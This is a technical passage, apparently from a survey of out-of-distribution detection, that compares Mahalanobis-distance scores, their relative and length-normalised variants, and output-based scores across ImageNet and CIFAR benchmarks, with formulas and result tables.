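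The remedy is to compare two explanations of an input. One is that it comes from class $k$, with density $p(z\mid k)$. The other is that it comes from a background distribution $p_0$, a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features together. The log of the ratio between the densities is

$$\log\frac{p(z\mid k)}{p_0(z)} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[M_k(z)-M_0(z)\right]+\text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every input and class, so the score can leave it out:

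$$s_{\text{RMD}}(x) = \min_k M_k(z) - M_0(z)$$

The relative Mahalanobis distance is the distance to the class Gaussian minus the distance to the background Gaussian, which Kamoi and Kobayashi used as a score. In a direction where all the class means coincide, the class and background Gaussians are identical, so their contributions cancel. Where the class means differ, the background Gaussian is wider, so for an outlying input it subtracts less than the class distance adds.

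Ren and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data. Two classes have 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means are −1 and +1 on the first feature and 0 on all the others. Unfamiliar inputs are centred on −3 and +3 on the first feature and look ordinary on the rest. The expected values follow from the formulas:

| Quantity | Familiar input | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
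| Contribution of the first feature to $M_k$ | 1 | 65 |
| Contribution of the other 1,023 features to $M_k$ | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Squared distance to the nearest class mean, $M_k$ | 1,024 | 1,088 |
| Squared distance to the overall mean, $M_0$ | 1,024 | 1,031.5 |
| Relative distance | 0 | 56.5 |

The first feature alone separates the groups easily, but the contribution of the other features varies from input to input with a standard deviation of about 45, which nearly hides the gap of 64 between the groups. In the simulation, the plain distance had an AUROC of 0.831, while the relative distance reached 1.0 because the random contributions are almost the same in $M_k$ and $M_0$.

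The subtraction also has a drawback. In the earlier example with prototypes at $(2,0)$ and $(-2,0)$, the relative distance is −0.8 both at the prototype $(2,0)$ and at the remote point $(2,10)$. Like the logits, it does not depend on the second feature, so it loses one of the main advantages of the Mahalanobis distance. It still detects $(10,0)$, where it is 44.

The next table gives AUROCs from Ren and colleagues for near-OOD tests. The DNA test has ten known classes of bacteria and 60 unknown ones. CLINC contains requests to a virtual assistant, including some outside the known categories. BERT is a language model.

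| Network | Test | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.801 | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.893 | 0.885 | 0.897 |
| Convolutional network | DNA | 0.665 | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| ViT, pretrained only | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | – | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.931 |
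| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | – | 0.755 | 0.920 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 0.970 | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | DNA | 0.720 | 0.559 | 0.720 |

The correction helps most when a network has not yet learned the task. A pretrained network encodes many properties of an input unrelated to the known classes, and fine-tuning seems to remove a lot of them. After fine-tuning, the plain distance is slightly better than the corrected one on two of the three tests in the table.

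The DNA test is the exception, because the plain distance got worse there as training went on. Between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, the convolutional network's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved along with accuracy.

Later results on ImageNet are mixed, as the example suggests. Müller and Hein found that, across 44 models, the relative distance reduced the average FPR95 from 62.5% to 58.8% on near-OOD images but raised it from 29.1% to 30.5% on far-OOD ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports negligible or negative gains for vision transformers.

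### The length of the feature vector

With the SwinV2, the relative distance lowers FPR95 on NINCO only from 58.2% to 48.2%. Müller and Hein attribute the rest of the problem to the feature norm, which affects the Mahalanobis distance but should vary little if the Gaussian model is right.

For a Gaussian class with mean $\mu$ and variances $\lambda_i$ along its main directions, the squared norm has

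$$\text{mean} = \|\mu\|^2+\sum_i\lambda_i, \qquad \text{variance} = \sum_i\left(2\lambda_i^2+4\mu_i^2\lambda_i\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the part of the mean along direction $i$. With many features, the random deviations largely average out. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared norm is about 1,024 give or take 45, so the norm itself is 32 give or take 0.7.

Müller and Hein drew samples from the Gaussians fitted to the SwinV2's features. The norms of these samples hardly varied within a class, whereas the norms of the real training features varied widely within and between classes and had heavy tails. For the ViT with the good detection results, the feature norms were roughly as the Gaussian model predicts.

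They separately tested the assumption that all classes share one covariance. For each class and direction, they squared the relative difference between the class's own variance and the shared one, then averaged the squares. The average was 0.26 for the SwinV2, so the variances typically differed by about half, and 0.05 for the ViT, a typical difference of about a fifth.

On the SwinV2, inputs with longer feature vectors got larger distances whether they were familiar or not. To check that length was the cause, Müller and Hein multiplied the feature vectors of the NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet ones unchanged. The detector flagged every NINCO image as unfamiliar when they doubled the length, and flagged none when they halved it or shrank the vectors to zero.

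The origin counts as familiar even though no training example lies there. In the simulated data of Ren and colleagues, its squared distance from either class mean is only 16, while an ordinary example averages 1,024. Small random deviations in each of the 1,024 features add to an ordinary example's distance, but the origin has no such deviations. No upper limit on distance can therefore accept the ordinary examples and reject the origin. These data are exactly Gaussian with a shared covariance, so failed assumptions can't be the whole explanation for this weakness.

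Images of a single colour or of simple noise activate a network only weakly, so their feature vectors are short, and Mahalanobis detectors often accept them. In a benchmark of 17 such tests, a detector fails a test if it accepts at least 10% of the images. With the plain distance, a ViT pretrained with CLIP failed 14 tests and the SwinV2 failed 10.

On many of the ImageNet models, the natural photos in NINCO had longer feature vectors than ImageNet images. This conflicts with the common finding that unfamiliar inputs have short feature vectors. Müller and Hein attribute that finding mostly to simple networks with very long training. A score that treats short vectors as unfamiliar may therefore fail on a modern pretrained model.

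### Scaling the features first

The remedy, called Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature vector by its length before doing anything else. The detector computes the class means $\tilde\mu_k$ and the shared covariance $\tilde\Sigma$ from the scaled training features, and scales each new input in the same way:

$$\tilde z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}, \qquad s(x) = \min_k\,(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_k)^\top\tilde\Sigma^{-1}(\tilde z-\tilde\mu_k)$$

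SSD+ had already scaled features before measuring distance, but only in networks trained with scaled features. Müller and Hein applied the same scaling to networks trained in the ordinary way. Unlike cosine similarity to the class means, their score accounts for the spread of features in each direction. On NINCO, it had a lower FPR95 than cosine similarity for 42 of the 44 models tested.

Scaling brought the SwinV2's features closer to both assumptions. Their tails became lighter, and the measure of unequal variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. False alarms also spread more evenly over the classes. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet test images, the rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 after. If every image had the same chance of rejection, the rejected images would come from more than 900 classes, so scaling removed only part of the unevenness.

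The main test covered 44 public ImageNet models and the five OOD datasets, two near-OOD and three far-OOD, of the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. The table gives the average FPR95 over all the models. Among the methods, GEN uses the entropy of the softmax probabilities, NNGuide multiplies the energy by a nearest-neighbour score, and ASH removes weak activations.

| Score | All five | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
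|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 52.7% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| Maximum logit | 49.0% | 62.0% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 53.0% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Energy with ReAct | 51.0% | 63.6% | 42.6% |
| ASH | 90.7% | 93.0% | 89.1% |
| GEN | 43.6% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| fDBD | 47.8% | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| NECO | 46.0% | 59.9% | 36.7% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 62.7% | 28.1% |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 48.9% | 69.5% | 35.1% |
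| NNGuide | 44.8% | 63.9% | 32.1% |
| One Gaussian per class, scaled features | 56.3% | 65.3% | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.5% | 29.1% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 52.9% | 23.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 58.8% | 30.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled features | 38.9% | 53.3% | 29.3% |

Mahalanobis++ has the lowest average in every column and is the best method on 30 of the 44 models. Once the features are scaled, subtracting the background distance no longer helps, even on near-OOD images. So the length of the feature vectors may have caused much of the problem that the relative distance was meant to correct.

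Scaling also fixed most of the failures on the noise tests. The CLIP-pretrained ViT and the SwinV2 failed none of the 17 tests afterwards. A few networks hardly improved, such as a ConvNeXt that went from 16 failures to 15.

The largest improvement was on a ResNet-50 trained with the supervised contrastive loss, which depends only on the directions of the feature vectors and so doesn't control their lengths. The network's FPR95 fell from 95.5%, about what a random score would get, to 44.5%. Three other methods still did slightly better on this network. The best was ASH, at 40.6%, though it was close to useless on most other models.

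### Models that did not improve

Scaling made the average FPR95 worse on three models:

| Model | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, augreg | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| ViT-L, augreg | 21.0% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% |

The first is the ViT from the start of this section. "Augreg" is a training recipe that combines image augmentation with regularisation. The feature norms of these two networks already varied little and did not correlate with the distance, so scaling had nothing to correct.

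The training recipe can make a large difference even when the architecture and pretrained weights are the same. Another version of the smaller ViT differed only in the last stage of training, which used a different learning rate and augmentation. Its accuracy was slightly higher, at 85.1%, but its feature norms varied widely, and the plain distance had an FPR95 of 54.2% instead of 25.7%. Scaling reduced this to 38.2%. Müller and Hein do not know why the plain distance works so well on features from the original recipe.

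The paper gives no reason for the ResNet-50's mixed results. Scaling improved its near-OOD results from 75.5% to 65.4% but worsened its far-OOD results from 32.2% to 43.0%. A ResNet-101 had the same pattern. In these networks, the length of the feature vector may help to detect far-OOD images, and scaling would remove that information.

### Is length 1 the right choice?

Scaling to length 1 removes all variation in length, but a detector could also remove only some of it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, divide each feature vector by a power of its norm:

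$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\|z\|^\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the plain distance, and with $\beta = 1$ it is Mahalanobis++. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ turns norms of 4 and 16 into 2 and 4. The best value varied widely between models and OOD datasets. It was sometimes negative, which exaggerates differences in norm.

To choose $\beta$ without unfamiliar images, Janiak and colleagues multiply two measurements of the familiar features. One estimates how many directions the data spread in around a typical point. The other is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Across models, the plain distance tended to detect unfamiliar images better when this product was lower. Within one model, however, their rule picks the $\beta$ at the product's most pronounced peak or trough, so it is hard to say what the product measures.

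The gain is small. Over 12 ImageNet transformers, the average FPR95 was 37.2% with the plain distance, 36.0% with scaling to length 1, and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. Most of the improvement from 36.0% to 35.3% came from two ViTs on which full scaling made results worse. For one of them, FPR95 was 35.7% without scaling, 38.7% with full scaling, and 35.8% with the chosen $\beta$. The rule is therefore most useful for avoiding scaling on a model that doesn't need it.

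Janiak and colleagues also found that the useful directions differ between models. Some models came close to their best FPR95 with only a few high-variance directions, while one ViT did best with mainly low-variance ones. Kamoi and Kobayashi may therefore disagree with Ren and colleagues because they used different networks as well as different unfamiliar images.

*MahaVar* keeps the scaling and adds information from the other class means. A familiar input is usually close to one mean and far from all the rest, so its distances vary more than those of an unfamiliar input that is moderately far from everything. The score subtracts this variance:

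$$s(x) = \min_k M_k(\tilde z) - \alpha\,\text{Var}_k\left[M_k(\tilde z)\right]$$

The average FPR95 across three ImageNet networks was 62.9% for the plain distance, 47.4% for Mahalanobis++ and 44.7% for MahaVar. The variance is a weak score by itself, with an AUROC of 0.599. The researchers set $\alpha$ with held-out images from OpenImage-O, one of the five OOD test datasets, so some of the gain may depend on having suitable unfamiliar images for tuning.

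Other researchers now apply the scaling routinely. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses it because a single direction can dominate the variance and make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies it to tissue images and also sets a separate threshold for each predicted class. In the example with classes A and B, separate thresholds of 1.96 and 5.9 units would leave 5% of each class's examples outside and remove the wide empty margin around A.

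## Do distances detect unfamiliar inputs better than output-based scores?

Neither kind of score is better in every setting. On convolutional networks trained from scratch, output-based scores usually do better on near-OOD images and distances on far-OOD ones. On large pretrained models, a distance can do better on both, as Mahalanobis++ did on average over 44 ImageNet models. Comparisons also disagree because many change the training as well as the score, or use test images that favour some methods.

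### A better-trained baseline

For several years, papers on open-set recognition compared their methods with a weak baseline. On the TinyImageNet test with 20 known classes, they quoted an AUROC of 0.577 for an ordinary network scored by softmax probability. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, traced this figure to networks that had made only 30 passes through the training data. They kept the same small network and cross-entropy loss, scored inputs by maximum logit, and improved the training step by step:

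| Training (each row adds to the one above) | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 passes, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger image augmentation | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5% | 0.784 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

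Detection was better where accuracy was higher. Across several datasets and three methods (an ordinary network with the softmax score, and two versions of reciprocal points), the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

Vaze and colleagues suggest two reasons. More accurate classifiers tend to be better calibrated (their confidence more closely matches how often they are right), so low confidence is a better sign that an input is unfamiliar. Training also lengthens the feature vectors of known images much more than those of unknown ones, and the maximum logit reflects this difference.

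Higher accuracy probably explains only part of the gain in detection. Up to the warm-up step, each extra point of accuracy came with about half a point of AUROC. Label smoothing trains the network toward a target below 100% for the correct class. Adding it next raised AUROC by 4.6 points but accuracy by only 1.7, so it seems to help detection directly.

The correlation is also weaker across different architectures. On ImageNet, it was almost perfect within the ResNet family, but across architectures it was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Krumpl and colleagues later tested 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training recipes. According to the summary of their results in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, average AUROC rose with accuracy at first,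 then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending training images together.

The next table compares the improved baseline with networks trained using prototypes or reciprocal points. All figures are AUROCs on TinyImageNet with the small network.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, original baseline | 0.577 |
| Reciprocal points (2020) | 0.702 |
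| Class Anchor Clustering | 0.760 |
| Reciprocal points (2021) | 0.782 |
| Prototype mining | 0.818 |
| Reciprocal points (2021), improved training | 0.825 |
| Cross-entropy, improved training, softmax probability | 0.827 |
| Cross-entropy, improved training, maximum logit | 0.830 |

Small gaps in this table mean little, because AUROC varies by about 1.5 points depending on how the classes are split into known and unknown, and the papers may not all have used the same splits. The baseline's gain of 25 points is far too large to be explained by different splits. With the same improved training, reciprocal points had an average AUROC over six datasets within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

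Vaze and colleagues also built harder tests, because the usual ones leave unclear what counts as a new class. For a classifier trained on "Labrador" and "British Shorthair", a poodle is new if the classes are breeds but not if they are dogs and cats. Using 100 known bird species makes the basis for the classes much clearer. On bird species similar to the known ones, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.755 for reciprocal points. On similar ImageNet classes, reciprocal points were slightly ahead, at 0.740 against 0.728. The similarity of the unknown classes mattered much more than their number. Moving from dissimilar to similar ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points, whereas using ten times as many unknown classes lowered it by about 0.6.

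These results are strong evidence that a special loss shouldn't be judged against a poorly trained classifier. They are weaker evidence about distance scores, because Vaze and colleagues did not measure distance to the class means on their improved network. They did compare the maximum logit with published figures for Mahalanobis distance, averaged over six mostly far-OOD datasets. The maximum logit was better on CIFAR-10 (0.951 against 0.933) but worse on CIFAR-100 (0.808 against 0.841). The two scores came from different networks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the score.

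### Changing only the score

A fairer test applies many scores to the same network. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues did this with 20 scores. They trained a ResNet-18 on each of the smaller datasets and took a public ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs for some of the scores:

| Score | CIFAR-10: near | CIFAR-10: far | 200-class ImageNet: near | 200-class ImageNet: far | ImageNet: near | ImageNet: far |
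|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.829 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.939 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.922 | 0.826 | 0.881 | 0.770 | 0.864 |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
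| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.721 | 0.927 |

The k-nearest-neighbour distance detects far-OOD images better than the maximum logit in all three cases. On near-OOD images it does better only on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it is more than 5 points worse. The 20 scores did not include CTM, the cosine similarity to class means, but CTM had performed much like the k-nearest-neighbour distance when Wang and Xiao compared the two on these datasets.

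On ImageNet, the relative Mahalanobis distance detects near-OOD images slightly better than the maximum logit does, but it detects far-OOD images less well. One would expect this from a score that subtracts the background distance.

Of the methods compared, ASH, which is output-based, performed best on ImageNet and worst on CIFAR-10. It also did much worse on vision transformers than on ResNets, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did better on vision transformers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no single method performs best on all benchmarks.

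Special training gave mixed results too. On CIFAR-10, CIDER reached an AUROC of 0.907 on near-OOD images and 0.947 on far-OOD images, better than any score in the table. On ImageNet, its near-OOD AUROC was only 0.690. Networks trained with reciprocal points did worse than an ordinary network with the softmax score on both the near-OOD and far-OOD CIFAR-10 tests. They were also less accurate on the known classes (93.7% against 95.1%), which fits the correlation Vaze and colleagues found.

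All of these figures come from tests in which the familiar images are clean. When Zhang and colleagues added blurred, drawn and resampled versions of the known ImageNet classes to the familiar images, near-OOD AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most methods. The softmax score's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608. A detector that does well on the standard test may therefore raise many false alarms when the lighting or the camera changes.

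### Three levels of shift

In their *Systematic Analysis*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied when each family of scores does well. They tested 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on a larger dataset and then fine-tuned. The four training datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broader ones, and TinyImageNet.

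They used three levels of unfamiliarity instead of two. They ran every dataset through CLIP, computed four distances between each training dataset and each OOD dataset, and grouped the OOD datasets with a clustering algorithm. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the near group contained CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the mid group contained house numbers and the scene datasets LSUN and iSUN, and the far group contained textures and Places365 scenes.

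The study's main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that the system accepts but gets wrong, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. Many scores were nearly tied, so the study used statistical tests to find groups of scores that could not be distinguished from the best one. The table lists the scores that appeared most often in these groups.

| Task | VGG-13 | Fine-tuned transformer |
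|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on known classes | GEN, softmax probability | GEN, softmax probability |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, often NNGuide | No consistent winner |
| Mid-OOD | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA reconstruction error |
| Far-OOD | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual, ViM, pNML |

The residual score is ViM's feature term, $\|z^\perp\|$, on its own. Reconstruction error similarly measures what is lost by compressing the feature vector to the main directions of the training data. The kernel version allows these directions to curve. pNML is based mainly on the class probabilities.

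Probability scores are a natural choice for catching mistakes, because an image near the boundary between two known classes has a low top probability but may be close to both prototypes. On VGG-13, the best scores change from those based on logits to those based on angles and decision boundaries as the shift from the training data grows. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute this to the length of the feature vector. A far-OOD image with an unusually long vector gets large logits even if the vector points in an unusual direction. Neither CTM nor fDBD rates such an image as more familiar because of its vector's length.

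That explanation is plausible but was not tested directly, and it conflicts with Vaze and colleagues' finding that unknown images have short vectors. Another explanation, which fits the earlier examples, is that far-OOD images often differ from known ones in directions that don't affect the logits. At the point $(2,10)$, for example, CTM and fDBD flag the input as unfamiliar but the maximum logit does not.

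Some scores may have done well in the mid-OOD results for CIFAR by detecting that images had been resized. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier include the resized version of LSUN in these tests. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because its images contain obvious processing artefacts that make detection trivial.

Their version of CTM also uses the classifier's weight vectors as prototypes. This hardly matters on VGG-13, because the weight vectors and the centred class means are almost parallel. The published alignment measure corresponds to an overall cosine of 0.94 to 0.98. On the transformers the cosine was only 0.37 to 0.57, so CTM's poor results there are not evidence of how well the class means would have done.

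Mahalanobis++ is a better test of prototypes on the transformers because it uses the class means. It beat the plain Mahalanobis distance in 61% of the tests on transformers and 93% on VGG-13, but it was rarely in the best group on either. However, when Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried 21 of the scores on 47 ImageNet models, Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of the tests, more often than any other. Its success in the 44-model comparison therefore seems to depend on large-scale models and does not carry over to small datasets.

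Medical images fit the near/far pattern less well. Feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, where the multi-layer Mahalanobis distance did well even on near-OOD images. In a medical benchmark by Bungert and colleagues, no score beat the softmax probability across all sources of failure. The two findings are compatible because Bungert and colleagues also counted ordinary misclassifications as failures, and probability scores are best at catching these.

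### Predicting the best score from neural collapse

If the best score depends on how a network arranges its features, measuring that arrangement might show which score to use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that networks with similar degrees of neural collapse also tended to rank the 22 scores similarly. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on how the networks had been trained. They then built a predictor:

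1. For each VGG-13 network, compute eight measures of collapse from the training data. These include how tight the classes are, how evenly the class means spread out, and how well the weight vectors align with them.
2. For each score, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the eight measures whether the score belongs to the best group.
3. For a new network, compute the same measures and shortlist every score with a predicted probability of at least 0.5.

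The predictor tends to select CTM when classes are tight and well aligned with the weight vectors, and fDBD or NCI when the alignment is poor. It requires unfamiliar images for the VGG-13 networks it is trained on, but not for the new network.

The researchers measured the shortlist's regret, which is how much worse its best score is than the best of all the scores. The table gives the average regret in AUGRC, multiplied by 1,000. The last column shows the regret from always using the score named in brackets.

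| New networks | Shift | Predicted shortlist | Random shortlist of equal size | One fixed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Near | 0.93 | 1.46 | 2.08 (CTM) |
| ResNet-18 | Mid | 0.88 | 1.38 | 3.56 (CTM) |
| ResNet-18 | Far | 0.50 | 1.43 | 2.57 (CTM) |
| 47 ImageNet models | All | 1.05 | 1.25 | 4.64 (NNGuide) |
| ConvNeXt models only | All | 1.44 | 0.89 | 0.91 (Mahalanobis++) |
| Frozen DINOv2 and CLIP | Far | 8.08 | – | 0.85 (Mahalanobis++) |

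For ResNet-18, the predictor cuts regret by 55% to 80% compared with the best fixed score. But a shortlist contains about eight scores, and regret is measured only for the best of them. A random list achieves more than half of the improvement. A user would still have to pick one score from the list, and there is no obvious way to find the best one without unfamiliar images.

The prediction also does not transfer well to other kinds of network. Averaged over the 47 ImageNet models, the predicted list was not clearly better than a random one. It worked best for ResNet-50s that differed only in their training recipes, where near-OOD regret was 0.30, compared with 1.03 for a random list. For ConvNeXt models it did worse than a random list.

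The predictor failed most clearly on far-OOD images for classifiers built on frozen features from DINOv2 and CLIP. These networks were much less collapsed than the VGG-13 networks in its training data, and Mahalanobis++ did very well on them. The predictor shortlisted Mahalanobis++ for only 32% of the new models because it had rarely been among the best scores on VGG-13.

### Combining features and logits

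Since logits and distances make different mistakes, several methods combine them. ViM's name, short for virtual-logit matching, comes from another way to write its sum of residual and energy. The scaled length of the residual becomes the logit of an extra "unknown" class:

$$p_{\text{unknown}}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha\|z^\perp\|}}{e^{\alpha\|z^\perp\|}+\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

This probability ranks inputs exactly as $\alpha\|z^\perp\| + E(x)$ does. OpenMax also adds an unknown class but uses only information already in the logits.

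On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ViM had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit on far-OOD images (0.927 vs. 0.896) but a lower one on near-OOD images (0.721 vs. 0.765). If a near-OOD image has a residual similar to those of in-distribution images, ViM's residual term mostly adds noise to a useful logit.

NNGuide multiplies the two kinds of evidence. It finds the $k$ training examples $x_i$ nearest to the input, with features $z_i$, and uses their energies and their cosine similarity to the input:

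$$s_{\text{NNGuide}}(x) = E(x)\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(-E(x_i)\right)\cos(z, z_i)$$

Familiar images normally have energies well below zero, so their NNGuide scores are large and negative. Suppose two images and all their neighbours have an energy of −12. If one image has an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to its neighbours and the other has 0.6, their scores are −137 and −86. Energy alone could not separate them, but NNGuide ranks the image with the more distant neighbours as more unfamiliar.

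Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier expect this to help when several known classes lie close together. An unfamiliar image in the middle of such a group can get a moderately high logit from each class, and the energy score adds these up, so the total looks like one confident prediction. Its cosines with the neighbouring classes are lower, which corrects the score.

This correction can fail when the feature vector is long. If the second image's feature vector were twice as long, its energy would be about −24 and its score −173, so it would look more familiar than the first. The cosine can reduce the score's magnitude only by a bounded factor, but the energy grows in magnitude without bound as the vector gets longer. In the four-point example, with neighbours close to the right-hand prototype, NNGuide scores about −4 at the prototype, −0.8 at $(2,10)$ and −36 at $(10,0)$. Like ViM, it detects the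 input far off in a neglected direction but misses the one far beyond the prototype.

Filtering the features before scoring is a less computationally demanding way to change how the scores compare. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the directions in which the training data vary most, then computed the usual scores. On VGG-13, this improved the plain Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons and improved CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of comparisons. The filtered Mahalanobis distance was still not in the best-performing group.

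### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar test set

Some of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from mislabeled test images. Researchers usually build an OOD dataset from classes whose names don't appear in the training data, but a photo from such a class can still show an object from a training class. If the detector accepts that photo, the test counts a correct decision as an error.

Suppose 20% of the images in an OOD dataset show known objects and look like ordinary familiar images. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images will also accept 95% of these, so even a perfect detector gets an FPR95 of 19% and an AUROC of 0.9. A detector with a true FPR95 of 10% would appear to have 27%, and one with 30% would appear to have 43%. The contamination makes both look worse and shrinks the gap between them. It can also reverse their ranking if the mislabelled images are unusual examples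 of a known class and one detector flags such images more often than the other.

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found that many detectors work better than earlier tests suggested once test images containing known objects are removed. They built NINCO as a clean replacement test set for ImageNet models, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image by hand for known objects. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

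Some failures remained even with clean data. Many combinations of detector and classifier in *In or Out?* failed even simple tests with artificial images, so a detector that works with one classifier can't be assumed to work with another.

Zhang and colleagues cleaned their CIFAR benchmarks in a similar way, removing 1,203 images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 whose content overlapped with the known classes. Older results on the full datasets, including many for prototype methods, are therefore not exactly comparable with theirs. Rozumnyi and colleagues showed that the ImageNet validation set, which serves as familiar data, also contains errors.

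### Tuning on unfamiliar images

Distance methods often have more settings than output-based scores, so they gain more from tuning on unfamiliar images like those in the test. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the multi-layer Mahalanobis method of Lee and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers after tuning on other images of house numbers. In OpenOOD v1.5, it averaged 0.739 across four far-OOD datasets, including house numbers. The tests differ, but the gap is a good reason to distrust results that depend on this kind of tuning.

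Zhang and colleagues therefore tune every method on validation images whose classes do not occur in the test data. This is much fairer, but methods with adjustable settings keep some advantage. For ImageNet, the validation images come from OpenImage-O, the same collection as one of the three far-OOD test sets, so tuning can still fit these methods to the style of that collection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier avoid this by tuning only on familiar images.

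Zhang and colleagues tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a set of background images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, it reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.883, compared with 0.803 for the softmax score of an ordinary network. But the background images closely resembled TinyImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On far-OOD images, which looked quite different from the background images, AUROC rose only from 0.778 to 0.814.

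### Pretraining on the "unknown" classes

A test can also overstate how well a model detects unfamiliar inputs if the model saw the supposedly unknown classes during pretraining. In the ImageNet experiments of Vaze and colleagues, a vision transformer did not follow the usual relation between accuracy and detection. It had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which included the classes that the test treated as unknown. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 known classes removed the other labels, but probably not all of the features the network had learned for them.

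In their tests on birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues avoided this overlap by starting from a network pretrained on photos of places. Many later comparisons don't take this precaution. For example, one of OpenOOD v1.5's two near-OOD sets for ImageNet consists of 49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes, so any model pretrained on ImageNet-21K may have seen those classes with their correct labels.

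The problem also affects the comparison between VGG-13 and the fine-tuned transformer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's transformers were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes TinyImageNet. When these models were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on TinyImageNet as near-OOD data, many of the "unknown" objects had already appeared in their pretraining data. The difference between the two columns of winning scores may therefore come from the pretraining as much as from the architecture.

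Earlier exposure to a class can make it easier or harder to detect as unfamiliar. A model that has learned to tell foxes from dogs may keep them apart in feature space, which makes a fox easier to detect. But Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that fine-tuning on a broad "dog" class could also extend its boundary to include neighbouring foxes and wolves, because the fine-tuning data contains no examples of either to constrain it.

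Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on frozen features from DINOv2, a model pretrained without class labels. It beat a fully supervised network with the same architecture in every detection test on ImageNet. However, DINOv2's very large pretraining collection may well have included images of many of the test objects. The results are therefore a fair guide to detecting common objects that are missing from the classifier's list, but may be too optimistic for objects that DINOv2 has never seen.

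## When does an unfamiliar input land near a known class?

An unfamiliar input can land near a class prototype by accident. This can happen through feature collapse, in which the network discards the differences that set the input apart from the known class. Someone can also alter an input so that it lands there.

### Unusual features and unfamiliar inputs

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, which is what users want to know. Distance to a prototype only shows whether the input's features are unusual, and an input from a different source can have ordinary features.

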